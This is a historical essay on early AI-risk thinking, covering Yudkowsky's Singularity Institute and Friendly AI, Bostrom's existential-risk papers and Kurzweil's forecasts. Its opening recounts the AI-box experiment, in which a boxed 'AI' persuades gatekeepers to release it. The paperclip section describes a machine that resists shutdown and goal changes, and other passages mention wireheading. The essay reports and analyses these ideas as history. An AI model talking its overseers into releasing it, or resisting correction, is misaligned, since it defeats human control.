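Yudkowsky also ran a rough test of Vinge's claim that a confined superintelligence would talk its way out. He played an AI shut in a box and typed messages back and forth with a volunteer gatekeeper, who could let it out. Nathan Russell in March 2002, David McFadzean in July 2002 and Carl Shulman in August 2005 all let him out. Because he kept the conversations secret, nobody else could see what had persuaded them. Results from three volunteers who already took the subject seriously can't show what a trained guard would do. But they did count against anyone who was sure that no argument could work, since even a human had succeeded.

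According to the memoir, the list went quiet after a couple of years, but that is probably too early. The institute was still sending its news there in 2004, and readers remembered good discussions until the blog Overcoming Bias started in late 2006. In March 2011 a subscriber suggested formally closing the list and got a muted response. By then LessWrong was roughly a thousand times as active. The subscriber left soon afterwards, having seen only spam on the list in the meantime.

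### The founding of the Singularity Institute

In May 2000 Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", the design he had begun during the 1998 debate, in time for a Foresight Institute gathering. There he talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) about starting an organisation. The three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. The institute began accepting donations in April 2001, after becoming tax-exempt.

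With the new design, Yudkowsky thought a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had supposed, so a small private team could build it. On 1 September he marked large parts of the *Plan* obsolete, including its proposals for an AI industry and open-source development. The open-source method had supporters, including Adrian Tymes, who had built complex systems. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, an exchange of April 2001, Tymes told Yudkowsky that in practice nobody could build such a system without publishing detailed notes.

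Timelines gives the institute's official purpose from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The wording comes from the annual tax return, which organisations file after the year ends, so it is poor evidence of what the founders intended in July 2000. Yudkowsky was only starting to write about what "Friendly" meant that autumn.

### Why he expected a superintelligence to be good

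In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky recalled that he had once been "sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He had drawn the conclusion from the history of thought. A Neanderthal could not have understood Socrates, and Socrates could not have foreseen the nineteenth century. Yudkowsky believed that he himself would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years, and that at least as many fundamental arguments remained for someone to discover. His reasoning went roughly like this:

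1. Moral questions have right answers, which people find by thinking.
2. Less intelligent minds have got the answers wrong in the past, and humans are probably still getting them wrong.
3. A superintelligence would think better, and so would come closer to the right answers.
4. It would then act on them.
5. The best thing humans can do is to create it, not to tell it what to want.

On this view, giving the machine fixed goals would be like letting a Neanderthal write the law. The view also explains why Yudkowsky dreaded directors who might meddle, and why in 1998 he could accept even human extinction.

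The conclusion needs both the first and fourth steps, which are separate assumptions. There might be no moral truth to find, or there might be one that a machine understands perfectly but doesn't care about, as a person can master the rules of a religion without believing them. The history of human thought can't settle the second point, because its thinkers were all humans who already cared about fairness, suffering and the good opinion of others. Better arguments moved them because they had those concerns.

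### What changed his mind, and when

Yudkowsky gave up this view in stages. In September 2000 he set aside "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write what he expected to be a small supplement on Friendly AI. He circulated the first version on 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The supplement took up 740 kilobytes, more than twice the 360 kilobytes of the rest of the design.

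Yudkowsky published the finished work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), on 15 June. In it he asked whether a transhuman mind would benefit the world, and described the design features that a benevolent one would need. He also analysed how AI psychology was likely to differ from human psychology, and how far the differences depended on the designers. He now thought a mind's kindness would depend at least partly on how it was built, not on its intelligence alone.

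Yudkowsky had found several ways that building an AI could go wrong. In a "subgoal stomp", a goal that the machine pursues only as a means displaces the end it was supposed to serve. In "wireheading", a machine that seeks a signal of success learns to produce the signal directly and stops doing the work. Neither failure requires malice or stupidity. To guard against such errors, the AI would treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence of what they had meant, not as final. It could then accept corrections and even look for mistakes in its own design.

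Yudkowsky's view had still only partly changed. On 19 April 2001, the day after he circulated the first version, he revised the *Principles*. He still considered it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, but no longer claimed to know whether its ethics would look like kindness and love. If there turned out to be no objective morality, he would choose endless growth for every human being as the goal. The Friendly AI was thus partly a fallback in case his first assumption was false.

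Worley took the same halfway position in his FAQ. He thought a Singularity that happened immediately would have a high chance of going wrong, because nobody had any experience of writing a general intelligence, let alone a Friendly one. In one of his examples, someone tells a machine to love its creator, and it turns the universe into copies of him. Yet Worley thought any serious project would easily avoid such blunders, expected the danger to decrease within a few years, and opposed delay. He wanted the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible", which left open what to do if speed and safety conflicted.

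By May 2004 the institute had a policy of starting no project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the net result would be positive for all of humanity. Emerson (2004) announced it in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*. According to the bulletin, the institute's design for an AI was close to completion but its theory of Friendliness was not, so the theory had to come first. The policy required the engineers to stop themselves, whereas four years earlier Yudkowsky had wanted to protect them from anyone who might stop them at the last minute.

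The same month, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) redefined the AI's goal as doing roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky still didn't trust present moral opinions and still wanted a better mind to improve on them. He had previously expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to arrive at the right goal wherever it started, but now he thought the improvement had to start from human wishes. On this point he now agreed with Bostrom's position of 1998.

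Yudkowsky later called the decisive step his "naturalistic awakening", and Timelines places it between 2000 and 2003. In blog posts from 2008, he criticised his younger self, recalling that he had taken up Friendliness as a precaution, in case life had no objective meaning, and had then kept repairing his old plan without admitting that it was wrong. He stopped when he came to see a superintelligence as a process that steers the world towards whatever its goals specify, with nothing in it to pull those goals towards what is right. He concluded that if he had built the machine he first wanted, it could have killed everyone.

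The documents of 2001 support Yudkowsky's account of his conversion, including the fallback and his reluctance to drop the first assumption, though people often make such accounts neater than the events were. He changed his mind because he tried to specify a good machine in detail and found how much he had been taking for granted, not because of any experiment or accident. That was a respectable reason, but it meant that people who had not done the same work, or did not accept his picture of how an AI would function, had little reason to follow him.

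### Praise and objections

Two well-known readers praised the institute's work. Goertzel called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in many years, and Drexler credited the institute with starting to close one of the largest gaps in people's understanding of where humanity was heading. Goertzel was working on a general AI of his own, so he could judge the technical side, and his support could not be assumed, since he had mocked the Extropians' politics in 2000. But both men already expected machines of this kind. Their praise shows that some people who shared the work's premises respected it, but it is little evidence of what other AI researchers thought of it.

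Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin accepted that superintelligent machines would be dangerous but thought the institute had left out politics. Hibbard (2003) called this a fundamental error in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky had written that any rules Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable", and that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would tend to be the most able to make an AI Friendly.

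Yudkowsky had some reason for his low opinion of Congress, which would have had to regulate a machine that nobody knew how to build. The second claim is harder to defend. It assumes that people who are skilled at making an AI powerful also tend to be skilled at making it safe, and interested in doing so. By his own account, he had worked for years on making AI powerful before he saw that making it safe was a problem. His distrust of government also predated the argument. In the *Plan*, he had suggested that the programmers might have to move to Australia or China to escape inconvenient laws, and in the *Principles* he traced the Singularitarians' dislike of regulation to libertarian science fiction.

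### Money and staff

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had guessed that setting up a bare legal shell would cost $1,000 to $12,000, that one or two projects would need $100,000 to $1 million, and that $100 million or more should definitely be enough to reach the Singularity. The institute operated near the bottom of this range in its first years. It launched the Flare language in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers with a book about rationality.

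Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and Michael Anissimov, a volunteer for two years, became advocacy director in April. Emerson's May bulletin lists all nine donors for March and April. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 of the roughly $9,000 total. Another donor gave $1,200, two gave $200 each, and five had pledged monthly sums that came to $280 in all. The institute was also trying to raise $10,000, plus another $10,000 in matching gifts, to pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary". He was one of two confirmed members of the team that was to build the world's first artificial general intelligence.

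By this time the institute had become more willing to seek publicity. In 2000 Yudkowsky had hoped that no television programme would take up the Singularity, but now his colleagues wanted to reach the audience of a Hollywood film. *I, Robot* was due to open on 16 July 2004, and Emerson asked for volunteers to build a website called "3 Laws Unsafe", which would explain why Asimov's laws of robotics, a popular idea of how to make AI safe, would not make a machine moral. He particularly wanted the site to rank high in searches for the film.

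In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Yudkowsky had always expected to find his donors. Peter Thiel, the first very rich donor, began matching other people's gifts that December.

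## Nick Bostrom, the World Transhumanist Association and academic work on existential risk

While Yudkowsky looked for programmers and donors, Nick Bostrom tried to interest academics in the same questions. Bostrom, a Swede, had studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and had joined the Extropians' list in the 1990s. In early 1998 he was working towards a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics.

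### An association for academics

On 2 February 1998 Bostrom announced the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) to the Extropians and asked for volunteers. Bostrom (1998) wrote in *Announcement* that the association's aim was "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". Membership would be free, and the WTA would publish a journal, hold conferences and tell the public about the risks of new technologies as well as the benefits. His co-founder was David Pearce, a British utilitarian who wanted to abolish suffering in humans and animals with drugs and, later, genetic engineering.

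The World Transhumanist Association was probably founded in 1998, the year Bostrom gave in both the announcement and his later history of the movement. Hughes, who became its secretary after a meeting in 2001, dates the founding to 1997. Bostrom mentioned that people had already been discussing the idea, which may explain the earlier date.

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) gave two reasons for starting the World Transhumanist Association. The founders wanted an organisation for transhumanists of every political view, and they wanted to free the subject from the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier groups. The association's writers differed from the libertarian Extropians in how they dealt with inequality. They conceded that the rich might buy greater intelligence first and use it to get richer. They suggested that a society that found this unacceptable could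 raise taxes and provide genetic enhancement free, like schooling.

Hughes describes the Extropians' first reaction to the World Transhumanist Association as tense, but More helped write its founding documents, and the Extropy Institute later became an affiliate.

### The Declaration and the FAQ

The association had two founding documents, a one-page Transhumanist Declaration and a long file of frequently asked questions (FAQ). Bostrom wrote most of the FAQ, with help from the Extropians' mailing list. In July 1998 he posted 28 draft questions and asked for answers of about two paragraphs each (Bostrom, 1998, *Let's work on the FAQ!*). Three days later he added a question on the Singularity, as well as questions on dangers and on superintelligence that Michael Nielsen had suggested (Bostrom, 1998, *FAQ*). More than fifty people commented on the drafts. The file had grown to more than 15,000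 words by 20 February 1999, when Bostrom announced that it was complete (Bostrom, 1999, *The FAQ is completed!*).

The fifth point of the Transhumanist Declaration states that it would be tragic if "technophobia" and needless bans prevented the benefits of technology, or if intelligent life went extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. The seventh point extends moral concern to artificial intellects. The Declaration does not mention superintelligence or the possibility that a machine might cause extinction.

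The FAQ was much more specific, especially after a revision in 2003. Bostrom wrote there that existing AI systems and their near-term successors posed no threat to human existence, but that a superintelligence could cause extinction if its goals amounted to indifference to human welfare. It might also serve only its programmers or the company that paid for it. He counted that as a disaster of the same order even if nobody died, since most people would permanently lose their share of the future. He recommended making friendliness to humans the machine's top goal, and cited Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. He also thought its builders should have to make a strong case that switching it on was safer than the alternatives before they did so.

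The requirement was more demanding than anything in the Extropians' principles and put the burden of proof on the builders, though nobody in 2003 had the power to impose it.

The association's board returned to the subject on 1 March 2005 with a unanimous statement on AI. The board demanded "adequate safeguards" for any system powerful enough to pose a risk in one of the statement's eight sentences. Four others were about what people would owe to sentient machines, and another raised the question of property and voting rights. First Things, a conservative religious magazine, reprinted the statement in *Should Machines One Day Be Given the Right to Vote* (2005). The commentary attacked the idea that machines could be given the vote while some disabled humans were denied personhood, and it did not discuss the sentence about safeguards.

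### Members and what they believed

Hughes counted 1,500 "basic members" of the World Transhumanist Association in early 2002. In 2005 Bostrom put the membership at about 3,000 people in more than 100 countries, and by 2007 it was around 5,000. The Extropy Institute's few hundred members, by contrast, had paid to join.

The association surveyed its members in 2003, 2005 and 2007. Hughes (2007) reports in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* that the first two surveys together drew more than 1,100 responses, but dates the first to 2004. If each drew about half of those responses, fewer than one member in five answered in 2005.

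Their politics differed a good deal from those of the mostly libertarian Extropians. Hughes (2006) reported in *Politics of the WTA* that libertarians of all kinds made up 23 percent of the association's respondents in 2003 and 22 percent in 2005. The left as a whole, from American liberals to communists, made up 35 to 38 percent. Hughes successfully used these figures to rebut the charge that the association was socialist.

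Hughes also listed the ten statements that drew the most agreement in 2005. Some 94 percent thought people were more likely to benefit from new technology by embracing it than by trying to ban it, and 92 percent thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent. None of the ten is about danger. This doesn't show that members were unworried, since Hughes chose the statements by level of agreement, but worry was evidently not part of what defined a transhumanist.

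The 2007 survey included a question closer to the Singularity. Almost a third of respondents expected emerging technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds (2008) reported the percentages in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* without giving the number of respondents, and took the result to mean that many members were happily promoting something they expected to be terrible. "Cataclysmic" does suggest harm, but some members may have read it as "very sudden and very large". On either reading, about two-thirds of respondents from the largest transhumanist organisation did not predict such a change by 2040.

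### "How Long Before Superintelligence?"

Bostrom's papers did more than the association to put the list's arguments in a form academics could cite. "How Long Before Superintelligence?" appeared in 1998 in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*, a small journal that few philosophers or computer scientists would have seen. Most readers probably found the paper on his website. In it he argued that superhuman AI might arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

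The case began with hardware:

1. Moravec had worked out how much computing it would take to do the job of the human retina, and scaled this up to the whole brain. This gave about 10^14 operations a second.
2. Bostrom made a higher estimate, roughly 10^17, by counting the connections between neurons, much as the Extropians' FAQ did.
3. If computing power kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

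The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but that is only ten doublings, so even an error that large about the brain would move the date by just 10 to 15 years. This is the strongest part of the argument. Bostrom could not date progress in software in the same way. He suggested that neuroscientists might learn enough about how the brain learns for engineers to copy its methods, and that the resulting machine could then learn from experience, as an infant does. In a later postscript he wrote that he gave superintelligence less than an even chance of arriving by 2033, and had meant only that people should take the possibility seriously.

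Bostrom wrote little about danger in the paper. He thought people would build superior intellects if they could guarantee that these intellects would never harm humans, and would probably build them even without that guarantee, because each step towards them would be profitable.

### "Existential Risks"

Four years later, Bostrom made danger his main subject in "Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards". The paper appeared in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the new name of the association's journal, and was free to read online. Because Bostrom had founded the association, the journal's acceptance of the paper is weak evidence of what other scholars thought of it.

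Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world dictatorship that lasted forever might qualify even if it killed nobody, while a plague that killed a billion people would not if civilisation recovered. He separated these risks from ordinary disasters for practical reasons. People had learned to handle earthquakes, car accidents and even world wars by trial and error, which is impossible if the first error leaves no survivors. No single country has enough reason to pay for protection either, because all the others would benefit for free.

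Bostrom sorted the risks into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops into anything greater. In a "shriek", a few people or a single machine reach a posthuman state and shut out nearly everything that others would value. In a "whimper", what people value slowly disappears.

Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of how probable he thought they were, though he meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that humans live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Engineered diseases, accidents with self-copying nanomachines, asteroids and runaway global warming came lower. He also included a "flawed superintelligence" among the shrieks. To explain how a programming mistake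 could be fatal, he imagined a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent. In the revised FAQ, he called anything under 20 percent unduly optimistic. He had no way to calculate either number, and the difference between them shows that both were rough estimates. His rule for action, which didn't require a precise probability, was to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, since the details of a good future matter much less than having one at all.

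Others had studied human extinction before Bostrom, and he cited the philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996). But he complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. He gave the subject a name, a definition and a classification, which allowed people who worked on pandemics and people who worked on AI to see themselves as members of one field.

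### The paperclip example

"Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence," which contains Bostrom's best-known example, came out in 2003 in a conference volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics, perhaps the most obscure of his publishers. Again, most people must have read the paper on his website.

In the paper, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could have any goal at all, such as making as many paperclips as possible. In 1998 he had made the same point with park benches, and had found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine. Now he had an answer, which was that a well-meaning team might make a mistake in designing its goals. The reasoning can be filled in as follows:

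1. The machine judges every action by how many paperclips will result.
2. It is better than people at science, planning and persuasion, so it can get what it wants even if they object.
3. It has no point at which it has made enough, because one more paperclip always counts as an improvement.
4. Cities, farmland and human bodies consist of matter that it could use for factories or paperclips.
5. People might switch it off or give it another goal. Either would mean fewer paperclips, so it resists.
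6. It therefore converts first the Earth, and then "increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities", in the words that Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, quotes from the paper.

The machine feels no hatred and makes no mistake by its own standard. The example was a direct reply to Yudkowsky's view, held until about 2001, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be good.

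Ough retells Bostrom's paperclip story with a machine whose task is to improve the output of a paperclip factory. This makes the danger sound like a machine following a sensible order too literally. In Bostrom's version, the danger lies in the machine's most basic goal, which may be one that nobody intended.

The example shows that a machine can be highly intelligent and have a worthless goal, at least if it has one fixed goal, but not that engineers are likely to build such a machine. A system with many competing aims, or one that stopped after making a million paperclips, might behave differently. The second step also assumes that no rival machine or government is strong enough to intervene.

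Bostrom thought someone would eventually build a superintelligence if it was possible, so humanity would have to face the risk at some point. A friendly superintelligence could help prevent other disasters, especially nanotechnological war, whereas nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. He therefore preferred superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky had in 2000. The argument works only if the extra time without superintelligence is more dangerous than the mistakes caused by rushing, and Bostrom had no measurements of either.

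### The visionary fringe

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a professor at Cambridge, published *Our Final Century* in the same year as the paperclip paper. He gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100, and worried particularly about engineered diseases, which a few people might release out of malice or by mistake. But he placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe".

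He regarded the Singularity as far-fetched even though he took the risk of human extinction seriously. He already agreed with Bostrom that new technology might ruin civilisation within a lifetime and that scientists should say so publicly, and Bostrom cited the book in the FAQ as one of the few studies of the subject.

Nanotechnology, first on Bostrom's list, met more resistance. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that the molecular assemblers in Drexler's books were impossible. According to Bostrom, mainstream nanotechnologists tried to distance themselves from Drexler, although nobody had published a technical critique that found a significant flaw in his reasoning. Anyone who agreed with Smalley had some reason to doubt the rest of the list, since it came from the same circle of people.

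### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom had arrived at Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow by 2003. There he learned from the philosopher Julian Savulescu that James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, was planning to fund research on the future. Colleagues say Bostrom won Martin over by talking to him about existential risk at a university dinner, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded the Future of Humanity Institute for three years.

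The institute probably needed a private donor. Sandberg (2024) points out in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders prefer work with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline, and the institute began with none of these. Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first recruits, and the two already knew each other from the Extropians' list. Hanson later became a research associate, so the institute gave several people who had argued by email in the 1990s an academic base at Oxford.

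The Future of Humanity Institute had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and its first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement. Between November 2005 and July 2007 its staff produced 40 journal papers and 5 books, but Sandberg admits that they did some of this research just to pay the bills. They also had to produce work that other academics would recognise as scholarship, partly because faculty from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. Members had talked about the risk from AI for years, but it became a central research topic only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

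### *Global Catastrophic Risks*

In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković. Rees, who had published *Our Final Century* five years earlier, wrote the foreword. Specialists wrote about asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and other dangers. University libraries buy such books, so a student looking up supervolcanoes could now also find an argument about superintelligence.

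Yudkowsky, who had left school as a teenager and had no degree, wrote two chapters. One was about errors of judgment in how people think about disasters. The other, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", put the case he had developed since 2001 into a form that academics could assess. He thought the greatest danger of AI was that people would conclude too early that they understood it. He argued that they imagined a machine's mind as like a human one and expected it to be kind or cruel, when it might be as indifferent as Bostrom's paperclip maker.

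Yudkowsky distinguished philosophical failure, which is building the wrong thing, from technical failure, which is building something that doesn't work as its makers think. Revolutionaries fail philosophically when they set up the society they wanted and find that it makes people miserable. His example of technical failure was a neural network that army researchers had trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well in their tests but failed in use, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be a legend, but neural networks do make this kind of mistake.

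Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. As long as each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly less than one other atom to split, every reaction died away. When this factor reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky argued that AI research might likewise advance slowly for decades and then take off once each improvement led to slightly more than one further improvement of equal size. The comparison shows that slow progress at first doesn't guarantee slow progress later, but it doesn't show that the factor for AI would stay above one. Hanson's 1998 objection that improvements get harder to find applies fully to this argument.

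The institute also held a conference on the same subject in Oxford in July 2008, at which Yudkowsky spoke and AI was one of several topics. Sandberg and Bostrom circulated an informal questionnaire there. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent from superintelligent AI, 5 percent from nanotechnological weapons, and 19 percent from all causes together. People who attend a conference on catastrophe are likely to be more worried than most, so the figures cannot represent academic opinion, but even these participants typically thought extinction by AI unlikely.

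## Ray Kurzweil's books and Bill Joy's warning in Wired

Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy brought the subject to a mass readership, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote mainly for people who already thought about the far future. Kurzweil was an American inventor who had built the first reading machine for blind people. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that people would merge with intelligent machines and come close to immortality. Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read part of the book before it came out and was alarmed. In April 2000 he warned in *Wired* that the technologies Kurzweil looked forward to might drive humans to extinction.

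### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecasts depend on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, explained it roughly as follows:

1. In any evolutionary process, each stage supplies better methods for the next, so progress speeds up.
2. Technology is an evolutionary process, and it continues the one that produced human beings.
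3. When a technology succeeds, people spend more on improving it, so the rate of growth itself grows.
4. Every particular method reaches its limits, but another then takes over, so overall growth continues.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One way to reach this figure is to count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, and all ten add up to 20,460. By the same method, the whole twentieth century brought only about 20 years of progress. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total for the twenty-first century is nearer 15,000, which makes little difference to his argument.

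It is much less clear what a "year of progress" measures. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) plots fifteen lists of the most important events in history, by compilers including Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The gaps between events shrink steadily from the origin of life to the personal computer. But compilers know far more about recent events than remote ones, which alone would make the gaps shrink. Even Theodore Modis, the physicist who grouped the listed events into 28 clusters for one of Kurzweil's graphs, thought real growth follows an S-curve and eventually levels off.

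### From computing power to 2045

The evidence about computers is much better. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. This number doubled about every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law covered only integrated circuits, the fifth technology in the series after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over when flat chips reached their limits, no later than 2019. The trend had continued through four changes of technology, which was a good reason to expect it to continue through a fifth, though not a guarantee.

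He then used a curve fitted to these machines to estimate when a computer would match a brain:

1. A brain performs about 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. This uses the same numbers of neurons and connections as the Extropians' FAQ, but only 200 calculations a second for each connection.
2. According to the curve, $1,000 buys 10^x calculations a second, where x = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.
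3. For 2023, x is about 16, so $1,000 buys roughly one brain's worth of computing.
4. For 2049, x is about 26, so $1,000 buys as much computing as ten billion brains.

As in Bostrom's forecast, a large error in estimating the brain's computing power makes little difference to the date. Kurzweil calculated that an error by a factor of 100 would move it by only about six years. In 2005 he used a slightly lower estimate and gave the date as 2020.

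Kurzweil accepted that powerful hardware would not be intelligent without the right software, a point Vinge had come to regard as the strongest objection to his own forecast. Kurzweil's solution was to copy the brain. Researchers would first scan frozen brains in thin slices, and later send billions of microscopic robots, or nanobots, through the blood vessels of living ones. He expected good models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and by 2029 a computer that could pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges could not tell it from a person. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing data with insight, because data about the brain might grow exponentially while understanding grew at a steady pace. Linden's objection weakens the case for copying the brain, but someone might build an intelligent machine without understanding the brain at all.

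In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) dated the Singularity to 2045. He wrote that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he gave no clear reason why the great disruption should come at a billion times and not earlier. By his own forecasts, machines would have reached human level about sixteen years before then.

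Those sixteen years set Kurzweil apart from most of the people who had debated Vinge's essay. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after the first superhuman AI. Kurzweil also expected machines to redesign themselves ever faster, but his timetable gave people well over a decade to add machine intelligence to their brains. His optimism depends heavily on this interval. If machines improved much faster than he thought, people would face a superintelligence before they had merged with machines.

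### How Kurzweil described the dangers

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control", but this did not seem to trouble him. He thought superhuman intelligences would appear to unenhanced people as "transcendent servants", able to satisfy every human wish with a trivial part of their ability. He expected this because the machines would descend from human civilisation and so would still be human in the sense that mattered to him, but such descent would not ensure their loyalty. The essay discusses the dangers of engineered germs, runaway nanobots, and spies who put nanobots in the water supply to read or control people's thoughts, but it does not consider a superintelligence with harmful goals. Kurzweil concluded that the Singularity was "not a grave danger to be avoided" but the goal of civilisation.

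Kurzweil took the risk more seriously in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which has a 36-page chapter on the dangers of technology. He adopted Bostrom's term "existential risks" and reproduced Bostrom's classification of them. He also calculated how fast self-replicating nanobots could consume all living matter. Living things contain about 10^45 carbon atoms, and one nanobot might need a million of them, so 10^39 nanobots would use up all the carbon. A single nanobot could multiply to that number in 130 doublings. At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take about three and a half hours, but Kurzweil thought it would take weeks because the nanobots would have to travel.

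He expected advanced AI to eventually provide the defence against such nanobots. But he conceded that "unfriendly" AI, Yudkowsky's concern, would be an "even more compelling existential risk". The book mostly promises good things and gives this risk little space. Protection from unfriendly AI is one of four topics in a section of about six pages, alongside distributed energy and civil liberties. He thought the best protection was for society to value liberty, tolerance and knowledge, because AI would develop within that society and reflect its values.

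In the questions and answers that accompanied the book, an imaginary interviewer asks what will protect people from a pathological AI. Kurzweil answers that it would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI". The interviewer asks what happens if that one is unfriendly too, and Kurzweil replies that in history the more intelligent civilisation prevails. If so, people would have good reason to worry about a more intelligent civilisation that was not on their side.

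An attentive reader could learn from Kurzweil that superintelligence might cause extinction, but would find little about how a well-meaning engineer could bring this about. Kurzweil opens one section with a quotation from Good, but ends it before Good's condition that the machine be docile, which Vinge had quoted in full.

### Best-sellers, reviews and KurzweilAI.net

Reliable sales figures for Kurzweil's books are not public. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a magazine-style profile, called *The Age of Spiritual Machines* a best-seller, and Kurzweil's own biography lists *The Singularity Is Near* as a *New York Times* best-seller. Best-seller status does not show how many people finished either book, but both clearly reached far more people than the few thousand who belonged to transhumanist groups. The profile gave 2002 as the expected publication date of *The Singularity Is Near*, but Viking published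 the 652-page book in September 2005.

Reviewers mostly judged whether Kurzweil's forecasts, including his expectation that he would live for a very long time, were believable. John Searle, reviewing the 1999 book in *The New York Review of Books*, objected that a computer only manipulates symbols, so making it faster would not give it a mind. Janet Maslin's review of the 2005 book in *The New York Times* called much of Kurzweil's thinking "pie in the sky" and noted that he dwelt more on good outcomes than on risks. In *Nature*, the physicist Paul Davies found the book fun to read but advised "a huge dose of salt". Anthony Doerr was more impressed, calling it smart and persuasive in *The Boston Globe*.

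Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, opened in early 2001. It published essays by him and others in the field, including Vinge, and a regular digest of technology news. In the acknowledgments to his 2005 book, Kurzweil thanked a fifteen-person KurzweilAI.net team for help with research. Newcomers could learn about the subject from the site without following a mailing list with dozens of messages a day.

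The site and the Extropians' list drew on each other. When Kurzweil posted a summary of his planned book in February 2001, a subscriber called Hal admitted that the opening had hooked him. Molloy (2001), in *Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, then copied the whole text to the list in case it disappeared from the Web. Moravec, More and Broderick later checked parts of the finished book for Kurzweil, so people from the small circle that had debated Vinge's essay helped prepare the version that reached the public.

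In the opening that hooked Hal, Kurzweil promised readers $40 trillion, which he explained further on was the total for all of them. Shares were worth about $20 trillion, and he calculated that they would triple in value, a gain of $40 trillion, if investors understood exponential growth. He also argued that the boom of the 1990s had not been a bubble. By October 2002 the Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology companies, had fallen more than three-quarters from its March 2000 peak. The crash shows how unreliable his method was when he applied it to something other than hardware, though it doesn't refute his forecasts about computers, which kept improving throughout.

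### A conversation in a hotel bar

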